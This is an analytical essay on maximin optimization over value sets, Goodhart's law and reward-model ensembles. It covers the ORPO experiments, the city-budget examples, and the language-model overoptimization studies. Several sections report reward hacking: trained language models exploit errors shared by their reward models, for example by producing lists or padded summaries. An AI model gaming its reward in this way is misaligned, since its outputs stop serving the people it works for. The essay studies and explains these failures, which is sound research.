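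Applied strictly, the rule would therefore reject any policy with any chance of doing something new. Liu and colleagues avoid this when they compare policies by leaving unseen combinations out of the main worst-case scores and reporting separately how often they occur. They also suggest assigning such combinations an assumed minimum reward. That minimum sets the edge of the set in the directions without data, and it is another number that somebody has to supply.

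Even identifying the unseen combinations can be hard. In large environments, a neural network estimates p/q by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In the original version of ORPO, this network received so little training that its error stayed near its starting value. Training it properly raised the running time in one environment from about 7 hours to 37. In two environments, the better-trained network found no unseen combinations for any policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect it may have failed to detect rare events.

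### Five simulated tasks

The experiments cover five tasks, each with a proxy for training and a different true reward for evaluation:

- **Traffic:** self-driving cars merge onto a highway. The proxy uses speed in place of commute time.
- **Pandemic:** a government sets lockdown levels. The proxy omits the political cost.
- **Glucose:** a controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy measures the expected cost to the patient instead of the health risk.
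- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy adds a large bonus for standing at the sprinkler.
- **Language model:** a small reward model with 70 million parameters stands in for one with 8 billion.

In the table, ORPO\* is ORPO with the better-trained network. All scores are standardized so that the reference policy gets 0. The worst case excludes unseen combinations.

| Task and r | ORPO: true | ORPO: worst | ORPO\*: true | ORPO\*: worst | Maximin: true | Maximin: worst |
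|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 0.3 | 16.91 | −19,600 | 10.26 | −13,500 | 12.70 | −268 |
| Pandemic, 0.7 | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | 1.18 | −4,460,000 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Glucose, 0.9 | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −8.8 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes, 0.4 | 6.28 | −1.51 | 4.00 | −1.09 | 4.56 | −1.37 |
| Language model, 0.4 | 8.30 | −1.84 | not run | not run | 5.38 | −0.10 |

Maximin has the best worst case in four of the five tasks, often by a very large margin, but it earns less true reward than ordinary ORPO in three.

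In the tomato task, ORPO\* has the better worst case. Liu and colleagues reply that maximin is more robust once unseen combinations are counted, because it spends only about 1 step in 100,000 in them, compared with 3 for ORPO\*. But by their figures, maximin overtakes ORPO\* only if the assumed minimum reward is below about −13,500 standard deviations, which is hard to imagine for a reward that counts watered tomatoes.

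All the worst-case scores in the table are negative, including those for maximin. The reference policy scores exactly 0 under every member of the set, so a planner could have had a better guarantee in all five tasks by copying it. Training evidently did not reach the true maximin policy, and the guarantees it did achieve can't rule out reward hacking. Yet every maximin policy in the table earned more true reward than the reference policy, so the worst-case scores were poor predictors of true reward.

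A further test gives the method better support because it measures performance on more than the worst member of the set. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 lists of feature weights at each of several correlation levels and averaged each policy's score over them. Maximin had the highest average and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlation levels.

### Choosing r

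Everything above takes r as given, but Liu and colleagues write that "there is currently no principled method for selecting its optimal value". They trained a policy at each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case score, which gave 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This at least avoids using the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. ORPO's tuning does rely on it.

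However, picking the best score favours high values of r for a reason unrelated to the proxy's quality. Each policy faces the worst case for its own r, and a higher r generally means a milder opponent. The tomato policy trained at r = 0.4, for example, has a worst case of −1.66 when the opponent's r is 0.1 and −0.05 when it is 0.9. For glucose, this method picked r = 0.9, although the policy trained at 0.8 earned more true reward.

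For tomatoes, 0.2 would have been the better choice by the reported scores, because its worst case is −0.72, compared with −1.37 for 0.4. The choice of 0.4 makes sense only if unseen combinations count heavily, with a minimum reward below about −300.

The next table gives the true reward of the maximin policy for each r, in the original units. Higher is better throughout.

| r | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
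|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −1,313 | −16.31 | −150.2 | 7.79 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | −13.15 | −95.9 | 6.65 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1,359 | −11.20 | −33.3 | 1.02 |
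| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |

In 23 of the 36 cases, the policy trained for robustness earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by the definition the method is based on. In the traffic task, only the policies trained at r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 beat the reference. A small r should make the policy more cautious and keep it close to the reference, yet the policies trained at r = 0.1 are among the worst in every task. This again suggests that training didn't find the policy the formula specifies.

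Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4, when nothing is known about r. They base this on the traffic and tomato tasks. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, following this advice would have produced policies well below the reference.

They also propose estimating r from a sample of cases whose true reward is known. This would give the edge some empirical support, but perhaps not enough. With 50 independent cases and a sample correlation of 0.6, a standard 95 per cent interval for r runs from 0.39 to 0.75. In the traffic task, that range includes values of r that give better results than the reference policy and values that give far worse ones. And because the sample comes from the reference policy's behaviour, it provides no evidence about behaviour that the policy never shows.

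### Restricting the set to known features

A planner can shrink the set by assuming more about the reward functions in it. In a second version of the method, every reward function is a list of non-negative weights on known features. For traffic, these features are speed, acceleration and headway (the gap between vehicles). An opponent then can't assign a disastrous reward to one odd situation alone, because changing a weight affects every situation in which that feature appears.

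This version earned more true reward than the general one, 16.46 versus 12.70 for traffic and 3.65 versus 1.25 for the pandemic. It alone had guarantees better than the reference policy's. Under the worst weights on the proxy's own features, it scored 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, while the general version scored −0.06 and −1.11.

Liu and colleagues then scored the same policies against the worst weights on the features of the true reward, some of which hadn't appeared in training. Commute time replaced speed for traffic, and political cost was added for the pandemic. The restricted version's score fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic, while the general version's scores hardly changed. The restricted version now did worse than the general one in traffic but still did better in the pandemic. Both of its guarantees had depended on the list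 of features being complete.

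## Does a value set bring back extremal Goodhart?

Liu and colleagues' restricted method lost its guarantees once the true reward depended on features missing from its list. A similar problem can affect any planner who uses the maximin rule. The planner can't compute an option's true score, so they maximize the guaranteed value W(x) instead. W(x) is a single number used as a proxy for the goal, however many members the set has. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse one measure at a time, but remark in a footnote that several measures together follow similar dynamics.

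### Four ways a proxy can fail

Garrabrant first described the four types of Goodhart's law in an online post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples from basketball. In the regressional type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so the options with the highest proxy values tend to score high partly because of noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person is probably not as good as the best player at the time of the post, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall. In the causal type, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, taking up basketball doesn't make someone taller. In the adversarial type, other people exploit the proxy, for example by lying about their height to impress a scout.

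Garrabrant gives two reasons why extremal Goodhart occurs. Patterns tend to break at simple boundaries, and a very large proxy value is a simple boundary. Options with very large proxy values are also rare, so they could all be bad without noticeably weakening the observed correlation.

In Garrabrant's mathematical example, a proxy and a goal are correlated and follow a bell-shaped distribution, except that no option lies outside a large circle. Suppose both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 5. Among options with a proxy value of 3, the goal averages 2.4. This average peaks at about 2.7 when the proxy is near 3.7, then falls to 2.0 at a proxy value of 4.5 and to 0 at 5. Only about one option in 19,000 has a proxy value above 3.7, so this decline barely affects the overall correlation. A planner who picks the highest proxy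 value out of a few hundred options does well, but one who searches many trillions ends up near the edge of the circle at a proxy value close to 5, where the goal is close to 0.

Without the circle, the goal would average 0.8 times the proxy at every level. This shortfall is the regressional effect. The average would still rise with the proxy, so the planner should pick the highest proxy value.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds. In "model insufficiency", a simple model fits the observed range but fails outside it, like a straight line drawn through part of a curve. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

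### When the true function is in the set

If coverage holds, W(x) is never higher than the true score. Suppose B is the true function. A planner who maximizes only the proxy A picks (10, 0, 0), which scores 10 on A but 2 on B. W also gives this budget a score of 2. An option with a high W score must therefore have a high true score, so coverage rules out the kind of failure that makes extremal Goodhart dangerous.

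What remains is lost value. Let x\* be the maximin choice and b the truly best option. The true score of x\* is at least W(x\*), which is at least W(b), so

loss ≤ (true score of b) − W(b).

The loss can't exceed the amount by which W understates the best option, however much it understates the others. If A is true, the best budget is (10, 0, 0), which scores 10 and has a guaranteed value of 2, so the loss is at most 8. The actual loss is 4, because the maximin budget scores 6.

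Coverage also doesn't make W a reliable guide to whether a change is an improvement. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. By that standard, W is hackable with respect to the true values even when the set contains them. If A is true, moving from (10, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 0) raises W from 2 to 6 and lowers the true score from 10 to 6.

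Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version of the loss bound for systems that must learn from a fixed record and can't try anything new. They begin by noting that a planner who trusts estimates can lose value by overestimating the chosen option or by underestimating the best one. They call the first spurious correlation, because the planner chooses the option partly due to the error in its estimate.

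For example, suppose a city has tried 100 programmes that are all worth 0, and each trial's result has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The city has tried 99 of them 100 times each and one of them only once. The best average among the 99 will be about 0.25. The programme with a single trial beats that about 40 per cent of the time because its estimate is so noisy. If the city subtracts three standard errors from every estimate, the estimates for the 99 fall by 0.3 and the estimate for the single-trial programme falls by 3, so that programme ranks first less than 1 per cent of the time.

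When the penalties are large enough to cover every error, the reduced scores never exceed the true ones, and only the second problem remains. The loss is then at most twice the penalty on the best option (summed over the steps, if there are several). For a class of problems with linear structure, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. With limited data, then, any rule the planner uses will lose some value in the worst case.

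### The lowest score collects low errors

A planner can lose more than this if the members are noisy copies of one function. Choosing the highest of many estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and taking the lowest of many scores tends to pick one that is too low. For systems that use the lowest of several networks' estimates, *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes that estimate as, on average, roughly the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, where the multiple grows with the number of networks.

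An option's guaranteed value is the lowest score that any member of the set gives it. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, with equal spread and no bias, this value averages 0.56 standard deviations below the truth for two members, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

This would be harmless if it lowered every option's score equally, but some options have noisier scores than others. Suppose a clinic is truly worth 10 and a library 9, and the members' scores have standard deviations of 1 for the clinic and 0.2 for the library.

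| Number of members | Average lowest score, clinic | Average lowest score, library |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.44 | 8.89 |
| 10 | 8.46 | 8.69 |
| 100 | 7.49 | 8.50 |

The clinic usually wins with two members and the library with a hundred, although nobody has learned anything bad about the clinic. The average of the hundred scores for the clinic would have a standard error of only 0.1, so the planner would do much better to use the average here. Averaging makes sense in this case because the members differ only by chance, but it would hide a real conflict like the one between A and B.

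### When the true function is missing

Suppose the city's true weights are D = (0.5, 0.5, 1), so a unit for parks is worth twice as much as a unit for health or schools. Last year's budget was (3, 3, 4). The planner knows nothing about D and applies the maximin rule to A and B.

| Budget | A | B | W from A and B | True score (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's: (3, 3, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7 |
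| Maximin over A and B: (5, 5, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Maximin over A, B and D: (4.55, 4.55, 0.91) | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 |

The guaranteed value rises from 3.6 to 6, while the true score falls from 7 to 5. The planner believes that the change is an improvement under every acceptable view of what matters, but it leaves residents worse off.

W overstates the new budget's score by 1, but most of the damage comes from understating the old one's by 3.4. A change can do harm even if W never overstates any score. If the true weights were (0.6, 0.6, 1), each would be at least as high as the average of A's and B's weights for that feature, so W would be a valid lower limit for every budget even though the set didn't contain the true weights. The same change would still lower the true score from 7.6 to 6.

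### How much harm is possible?

The possible harm depends on how far the truth is from the set and on how much the planner changes. Write δ for the change from the status quo to the new option, and m for the member closest to D, counting mixtures as members. Then

D·δ = m·δ + (D − m)·δ.

The first term is at least the guaranteed gain, meaning the smallest gain that any member assigns to the change. The second term is smallest when the error D − m points directly against the change, and then equals minus the length of D − m times the length of δ. So

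true gain ≥ guaranteed gain − (distance from truth to set) × (size of change).

In the city, the closest member is (0.6, 0.6, 0), at a distance of 1.01 from D. The change is (2, 2, −4), with length 4.90, and its gain is 2.4 under both A and B. The true gain must therefore be at least 2.4 − 1.01 × 4.90 = −2.55, and it is −2. D is almost the worst function at that distance because it differs from the set mainly in the weight on parks, which the planner cuts most.

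The guaranteed gain is 0.49 per unit of the change's length, so the change is certain to be an improvement only if the truth lies within 0.49 of the set. A planner who suspects a larger error can expand the set by a ball whose radius is that error. This lowers the guaranteed gain by the radius times the length of the change, so the maximin rule would then reject the change.

The same error in the weights can do more harm when the planner has more power. If the city had 100 units and moved them in the same proportions, the true score would fall by 20 instead of 2. The possible harm increases with the size of the change, so a faulty set is most dangerous when the planner can reach extreme options.

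The true score may also rise before it falls. Suppose the city starts at (2, 2, 4), with two units unspent, and gradually changes the budget to raise the average of A and B as fast as possible. It first spends the spare money on health and schools, and the true score under D rises from 6 to 7. Once the money runs out, the city can raise the average further only by cutting parks, and the true score falls to 5. The guaranteed value rises throughout, from 2.4 to 3.6 and then to 6.

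*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how a system can stop optimizing a proxy before the true reward starts to fall. It assumes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most some known θ, so the set of possible rewards is a cone around the proxy. The system must stop as soon as continuing could lower the reward under any function in the cone. This cannot happen while the direction of change is within 90° − θ of the proxy.

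In the city, the angle between (0.6, 0.6, 0) and D is about 55°, so the direction of change must stay within 35° of the proxy. Spending the spare money on health and schools moves in exactly the proxy's direction, at 0°. Cutting parks to fund them is at 55°, which is over the limit, so the city stops at (3, 3, 4), where the true score is highest along this path. If the proxy was right and the true weights are (0.6, 0.6, 0), stopping there gives up a gain of 2.4. The method also needs a bound on θ large enough to include the true weights, which is the coverage requirement again.

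### Adding the missing member

Suppose someone on the council now proposes D and the planner adds it to the set. The maximin choice becomes about (4.55, 4.55, 0.91), which scores 5.45 under all three members. Coverage now holds, and the true score equals the guaranteed score, but it is still below the 7 that residents had last year.

The rule allows this because it compares total scores. Last year's budget scored only 3.6 under A and B, so the rule raises those two scores and lowers the score under D until all three are equal. It guarantees that the true score will be at least 5.45, but not that it will be higher than last year's.

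Measuring every member's score from the status quo would protect D, since no member's score could then fall, but it would also rule out any change. The mixture of 5/11 of (0.6, 0.6, 0) and 6/11 of D has the same weight, 0.545, on all three features. Every budget that spends all ten units has the same score under that mixture, so a change that raises the score under one member must lower it under another. The city would repeat last year's budget even if all its residents knew they wanted more parks, as long as the planner kept A and B in the set.

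Every reward function in Liu and colleagues' correlation-based set gives the reference policy the same average score, so that policy serves as a fixed baseline. They prove that if the true reward is in the set, and a policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does, then the policy's guaranteed value is a lower limit on its true improvement over the reference policy. A positive guaranteed value would then rule out reward hacking.

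### Features that nobody mentioned

Parks lost all their money because no member of the original set included them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens quite generally. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the features. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest level there.

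The proof is that if an unmentioned feature were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned feature, which would raise the proxy.

This theorem also applies to a finite value set. It only requires the proxy to be continuous and to rise whenever a feature it includes rises. If every member of the set has these properties, so does the lowest of their scores. A and B both put positive weight on health and schools, so W rises when either feature rises, and the theorem applies to W directly. Adding a hundred more members with positive weights on health and schools would make no difference to parks unless at least one of them included parks.

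Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no feature can fall below 0 and that the system starts with 3 for revenue, 3 for quality, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, a total of 18. If it maximizes revenue plus quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to 0. The total drops to 14.1, whereas an even split would give 20. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, maximizing any pair of features eventually reduced overall utility.

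Minimizing a feature isn't always bad, so they look for a condition under which it must be. Their condition, compactness, roughly requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very undesirable. If compactness holds, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough.

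The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak. Suppose someone values happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to about (4.25, 0). This lowers x + y from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish the loss from the gain.

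It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The city is another example. If amounts could go below zero, the city could keep moving money from health to parks and raise its score under D without limit, so compactness fails. The maximin budget still lowers the true score from 7 to 5.

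Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum in the status quo and every available option that minimizes this feature is worse than the status quo. Together with the first theorem, the condition implies that maximizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. The city meets the condition, since no budget without parks scores more than 5 under D and last year's scored 7. If last year's budget had been (2, 2, 1), with half the money unspent, it would have scored 3, and the maximin rule would have raised the true score to 5 despite closing the parks.

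Neth's condition is easier to apply because it is about a state of the world that people can observe. Someone who doesn't know the true weights may still be confident that a city with no parks would be worse than the present one. But the condition covers only the end point, so a planner can't use it to work out how far it is safe to go.

Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy. If D is the truth, the best budget is (0, 0, 10), which scores 10, so the city loses 5 compared with the best option and 2 compared with doing nothing. Finding out what residents want before choosing would be worth up to 5.

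Leaving something valuable out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order, though it sometimes gives equal reward to sets that differ in value. This changes if the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic has an expected reward of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5, so the reward ranks the two in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can use any lottery over policies, a reward that isn't constant and doesn't rank policies exactly as their true value does must rank some pair in the wrong order. A city that can divide its money freely can make the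 same fine trade-offs.

### Protecting what the set leaves out

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to hold the unmentioned features constant. A gain in the proxy is then a true gain if the proxy values the mentioned features correctly. If last year's budget had been (5, 1, 4), the city could keep parks at 4 and move to (3, 3, 4), which would raise W from 2 to 3.6 and leave the score under D at 7. But the planner has to know which features to hold constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the list is long and unknown.

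They also let a person switch the robot off or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may behave as badly as possible between those moments, the maximin strategy is to switch it off immediately, because it could otherwise destroy a large amount of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. They get a more useful answer by assuming that the robot wastes nothing. The person should then include in the proxy the features where a small amount of resources would currently add most to true utility, and revise the list as the world changes.

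If a city whose true weights are D could list only one feature, it should have listed parks. But Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, and this remedy requires them to know how much every feature matters. Neth is similarly cautious about using a set of proxies and doing well on all of them. This can help, but the whole set can still miss a feature that nobody can measure.

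### Is this extremal Goodhart?

With D, the weights are wrong for every budget, so this looks more like a relationship that was never right than one that breaks down at extremes. Each unit taken from parks lowers the true score by half a point, whether it is the first or the last.

Whether a value set brings back extremal Goodhart depends on what the planner has observed. Suppose the city's past budgets varied in size but always kept the proportions 3 to 3 to 4. Then W was always 0.36 per unit spent and the true score 0.7, so the two were perfectly correlated. The correlation disappears when the planner keeps the total fixed and changes the proportions to reach a higher W than any past budget had. This fits Garrabrant's definition, because the new budget is outside the range in which the planner observed the correlation.

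A set can also be exactly right for all ordinary options. Suppose health and schools are each worth 0.6 points per unit, and parks make no difference as long as they get at least one unit. Below that, playgrounds become dangerous, and the true score falls by 5 points for each missing unit.

| Budget | W from A and B | True score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| (4, 4, 2) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 1) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
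| (4.75, 4.75, 0.5) | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 6 | 1 |

For every budget with at least one unit for parks, the true score equals the average of A and B, so coverage seems to hold, and asking about such budgets would never reveal a problem. But the maximin rule picks (5, 5, 0), where W is six times the true score. This is extremal Goodhart in the strict sense, because the planner reaches the change in regime only by optimizing. Coverage has to hold for the options the planner might choose, and evidence about ordinary options can't establish that.

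The main argument against equating a value set with a single proxy is that W overstates an option only if every member does. One member that valued playground safety correctly would have kept W from overstating (5, 5, 0). Suppose each member badly overstates one option in a hundred, independently of the others. Three members would then all badly overstate only one option in a million, and a planner who considers a thousand options would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting such an option.

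More search weakens this protection. A system that considers a billion options would find about a thousand that all three members overstate, and the maximin rule would favour them because their lowest scores are too high. With eight independent members, the expected number falls to 0.0000001, so a few extra members can offset an enormous increase in search. But if all the members share an error on one option in a thousand, the system would find a million such options, however many members the planner added. Members that come from the same survey, council or training data may well share such errors.

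## What happened when AI systems were trained on the lowest of several scores?

Experiments on language models give some idea of how common shared errors are. Researchers have trained several reward models for the same task and scored each response by the lowest reward any of them gives it. This is close to using the maximin rule with a small value set.

### From reward models to a maximin rule

People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one in each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use its scores to get better responses from the language model. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model generates n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring responses more often. They usually subtract from the score a penalty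 for moving away from the original model, based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

If developers optimize too hard, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. If developers use best-of-n and score each response by the lowest reward any model in the ensemble gives it, the feasible set is the n responses, the value set is the ensemble, and a response's lowest reward is its guaranteed value W(x).

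In reinforcement learning, the ensemble method matches the maximin rule less closely. The maximin rule averages each member's scores over everything the language model might write, then takes the lowest average. The ensemble method takes the lowest score for each response and then averages, so an opponent can pick a different member for each response. When the city could fund only one of two indivisible projects, tossing a coin guaranteed an expected score of 6. If the planner took the lowest score for each project first, the coin toss would be worth only 2, the same as either project. Training on the lowest score is therefore more cautious than the maximin rule and does not reward hedging.

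### A promising start

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and all give another response a score of 1. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1, but its lowest score is −1, compared with 1 for the second. The variance of the first response's scores is 1.44, so subtracting half the variance from its mean gives 0.68, which is also below the second response's 1.

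*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three rules come from one formula. In it, an opponent can put more weight on the members with low scores but incurs a penalty for departing from equal weights. A very high penalty gives the mean, and a penalty close to zero gives the lowest score. For penalties in between, the result is exactly the mean minus a multiple of the variance when the scores follow a bell curve.

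Coste and colleagues used a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses. They trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on those labels. In some runs they mislabelled 25 per cent of the pairs, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. These differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data.

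With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of them were wrong. Selecting by the lowest score or with the variance penalty caused no overoptimization. Selecting by the mean caused some when the labels were noisy, but still produced good responses. In the noisy runs, the response chosen by the lowest score beat a single reward model's choice 58.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for the mean.

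In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it by themselves. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell significantly.

Coste and colleagues argue that using the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model in the ensemble doesn't overestimate the true reward. Under that condition, the lowest score can't overstate a response's quality, but quality can still fall, as the city's true score did when the city closed the parks.

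### Failures that every member shared

Five reward models that differ only in their seeds may not be diverse enough to correct for one another's errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by varying pretraining too. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task, for a total of 25 per task and size. The five members of a "finetune ensemble" share a pretrained model, while each member of a "pretrain ensemble" has its own.

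The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but often gave their highest scores to different responses. When two of the largest reward models scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the same one the top score 43 per cent of the time if they were built from the same pretrained model, and 26 per cent of the time if they weren't.

Comparisons between responses do not determine a reward model's zero point, so the researchers had to fix it for each model before they could use the lowest score. They added a small penalty during training that pushes the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

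The next table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-n beat one from the original language model, according to a still larger reward model. All the reward models in the table have 3 billion parameters.

| Scoring rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, lowest score | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
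| Pretrain ensemble, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, and pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles that used the same rule. But the mean beat the lowest score in all four comparisons, as one would expect if the ensemble members are noisy copies of one function. The lowest score was slightly ahead only for summaries with the smallest reward models, where pretrain ensembles reached 72.7 per cent with the lowest score and 72.1 per cent with the mean.

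Eisenstein and colleagues found the lowest score inferior overall, and their reported reinforcement learning results cover only the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. In those experiments, pretrain ensembles again did best, but they didn't stop the language model from exploiting errors that all the members made:

- **Dialogue:** about 8 per cent of the responses in the human preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the language model's responses were lists.
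- **Summaries of online posts:** the summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled.
- **Factual news summaries:** the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

The ensembles in these tests used the mean score. Using the lowest score wouldn't have helped where all the members agreed, because a change that raises every member's score also raises the lowest one. It might have helped with the lists, because when the researchers trained a language model on each member separately, only three of the five models produced about that many lists.

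Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake about cases far from their training data. Optimization pushes the language model towards those distant cases, so an ensemble doesn't prevent this form of extremal Goodhart.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Could developers detect a shared error by examining the scores more carefully? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that they can't without outside evidence or further assumptions. After putting the scorers on a common scale, they write scorer j's score for response a as

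rⱼ(a) = q(a) + bⱼ + eⱼ(a),

where q(a) is the true quality, bⱼ is a constant for the prompt, and eⱼ(a) is an error that depends on the response and averages zero across the responses the language model might write.

For any function h(a) that also averages zero, adding h(a) to the true quality q(a) and subtracting it from every scorer's error eⱼ(a) leaves every score the same. Anything that developers compute from the scores alone therefore stays the same too, including the mean, the lowest score and the amount of disagreement.

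For example, suppose half of the responses are lists, and every scorer rates lists two points above plain paragraphs. Lists may really be two points better, or the two formats may be equally good, with every scorer overrating lists by one point and underrating paragraphs by one. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers need something from outside the ensemble, such as a maths problem with a known answer, to tell them apart.

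Afrin and Shihab also work through a simple case in which each error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ. All the parts are independent, and the individual parts have equal variance. With J scorers,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

The shared part, c, doesn't appear in the second formula, so the amount of disagreement between scorers doesn't show how large it is. Scorers can agree closely when they are all wrong, and their mean can be accurate even when they disagree a great deal. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove c either. If the constants are zero, the lowest score is q + c + min uⱼ.

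### How much more search can exploit

Suppose the language model writes K responses and developers keep the one with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from the constant for the prompt, the expected amount by which this score overstates the response's quality is at most

√(2v log K),

where v is a bound on the spread of the mean's error. For errors that follow a bell curve, v can be their variance. The bound requires that extreme errors be no more common than under such a curve. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice as large.

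For example, suppose each of five scorers has an error variance of 1 and the errors of any two scorers have a correlation of 0.5. Then v is 0.6, and the bound for 32 responses is 2.04. The bound would be 2.63 with a single scorer and would still be 1.86 with infinitely many, because averaging can't remove the shared half of the variance. Increasing the number of responses from 32 to about a million doubles each bound.

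These results apply to the mean and other fixed weighted averages. The lowest score isn't a fixed average, because the scorer that provides it changes from one response to the next. It never exceeds any one member's score, however, so a weaker bound holds. If the constants are zero, the lowest score's expected overstatement is at most the bound for a single scorer, which is 2.63 in this example. This bound stays the same however many scorers the ensemble has.

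The bound for the mean also assumes that the errors behave in the same general way throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this assumption by moving the language model towards responses the scorers judge inaccurately.

### Tests on real models

Afrin and Shihab measured how far the errors of four reward models from three model families overlapped, and found that the four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent scorers. With 32 responses per prompt, using these four scorers instead of one reduced the overstatement by about a third for one language model and nearly half for another, but it reduced the loss of quality by only 10 and 16 per cent. Each comparison used only one group of four scorers, so it can't separate the effect of having more scorers from the effect of the particular scorers chosen.

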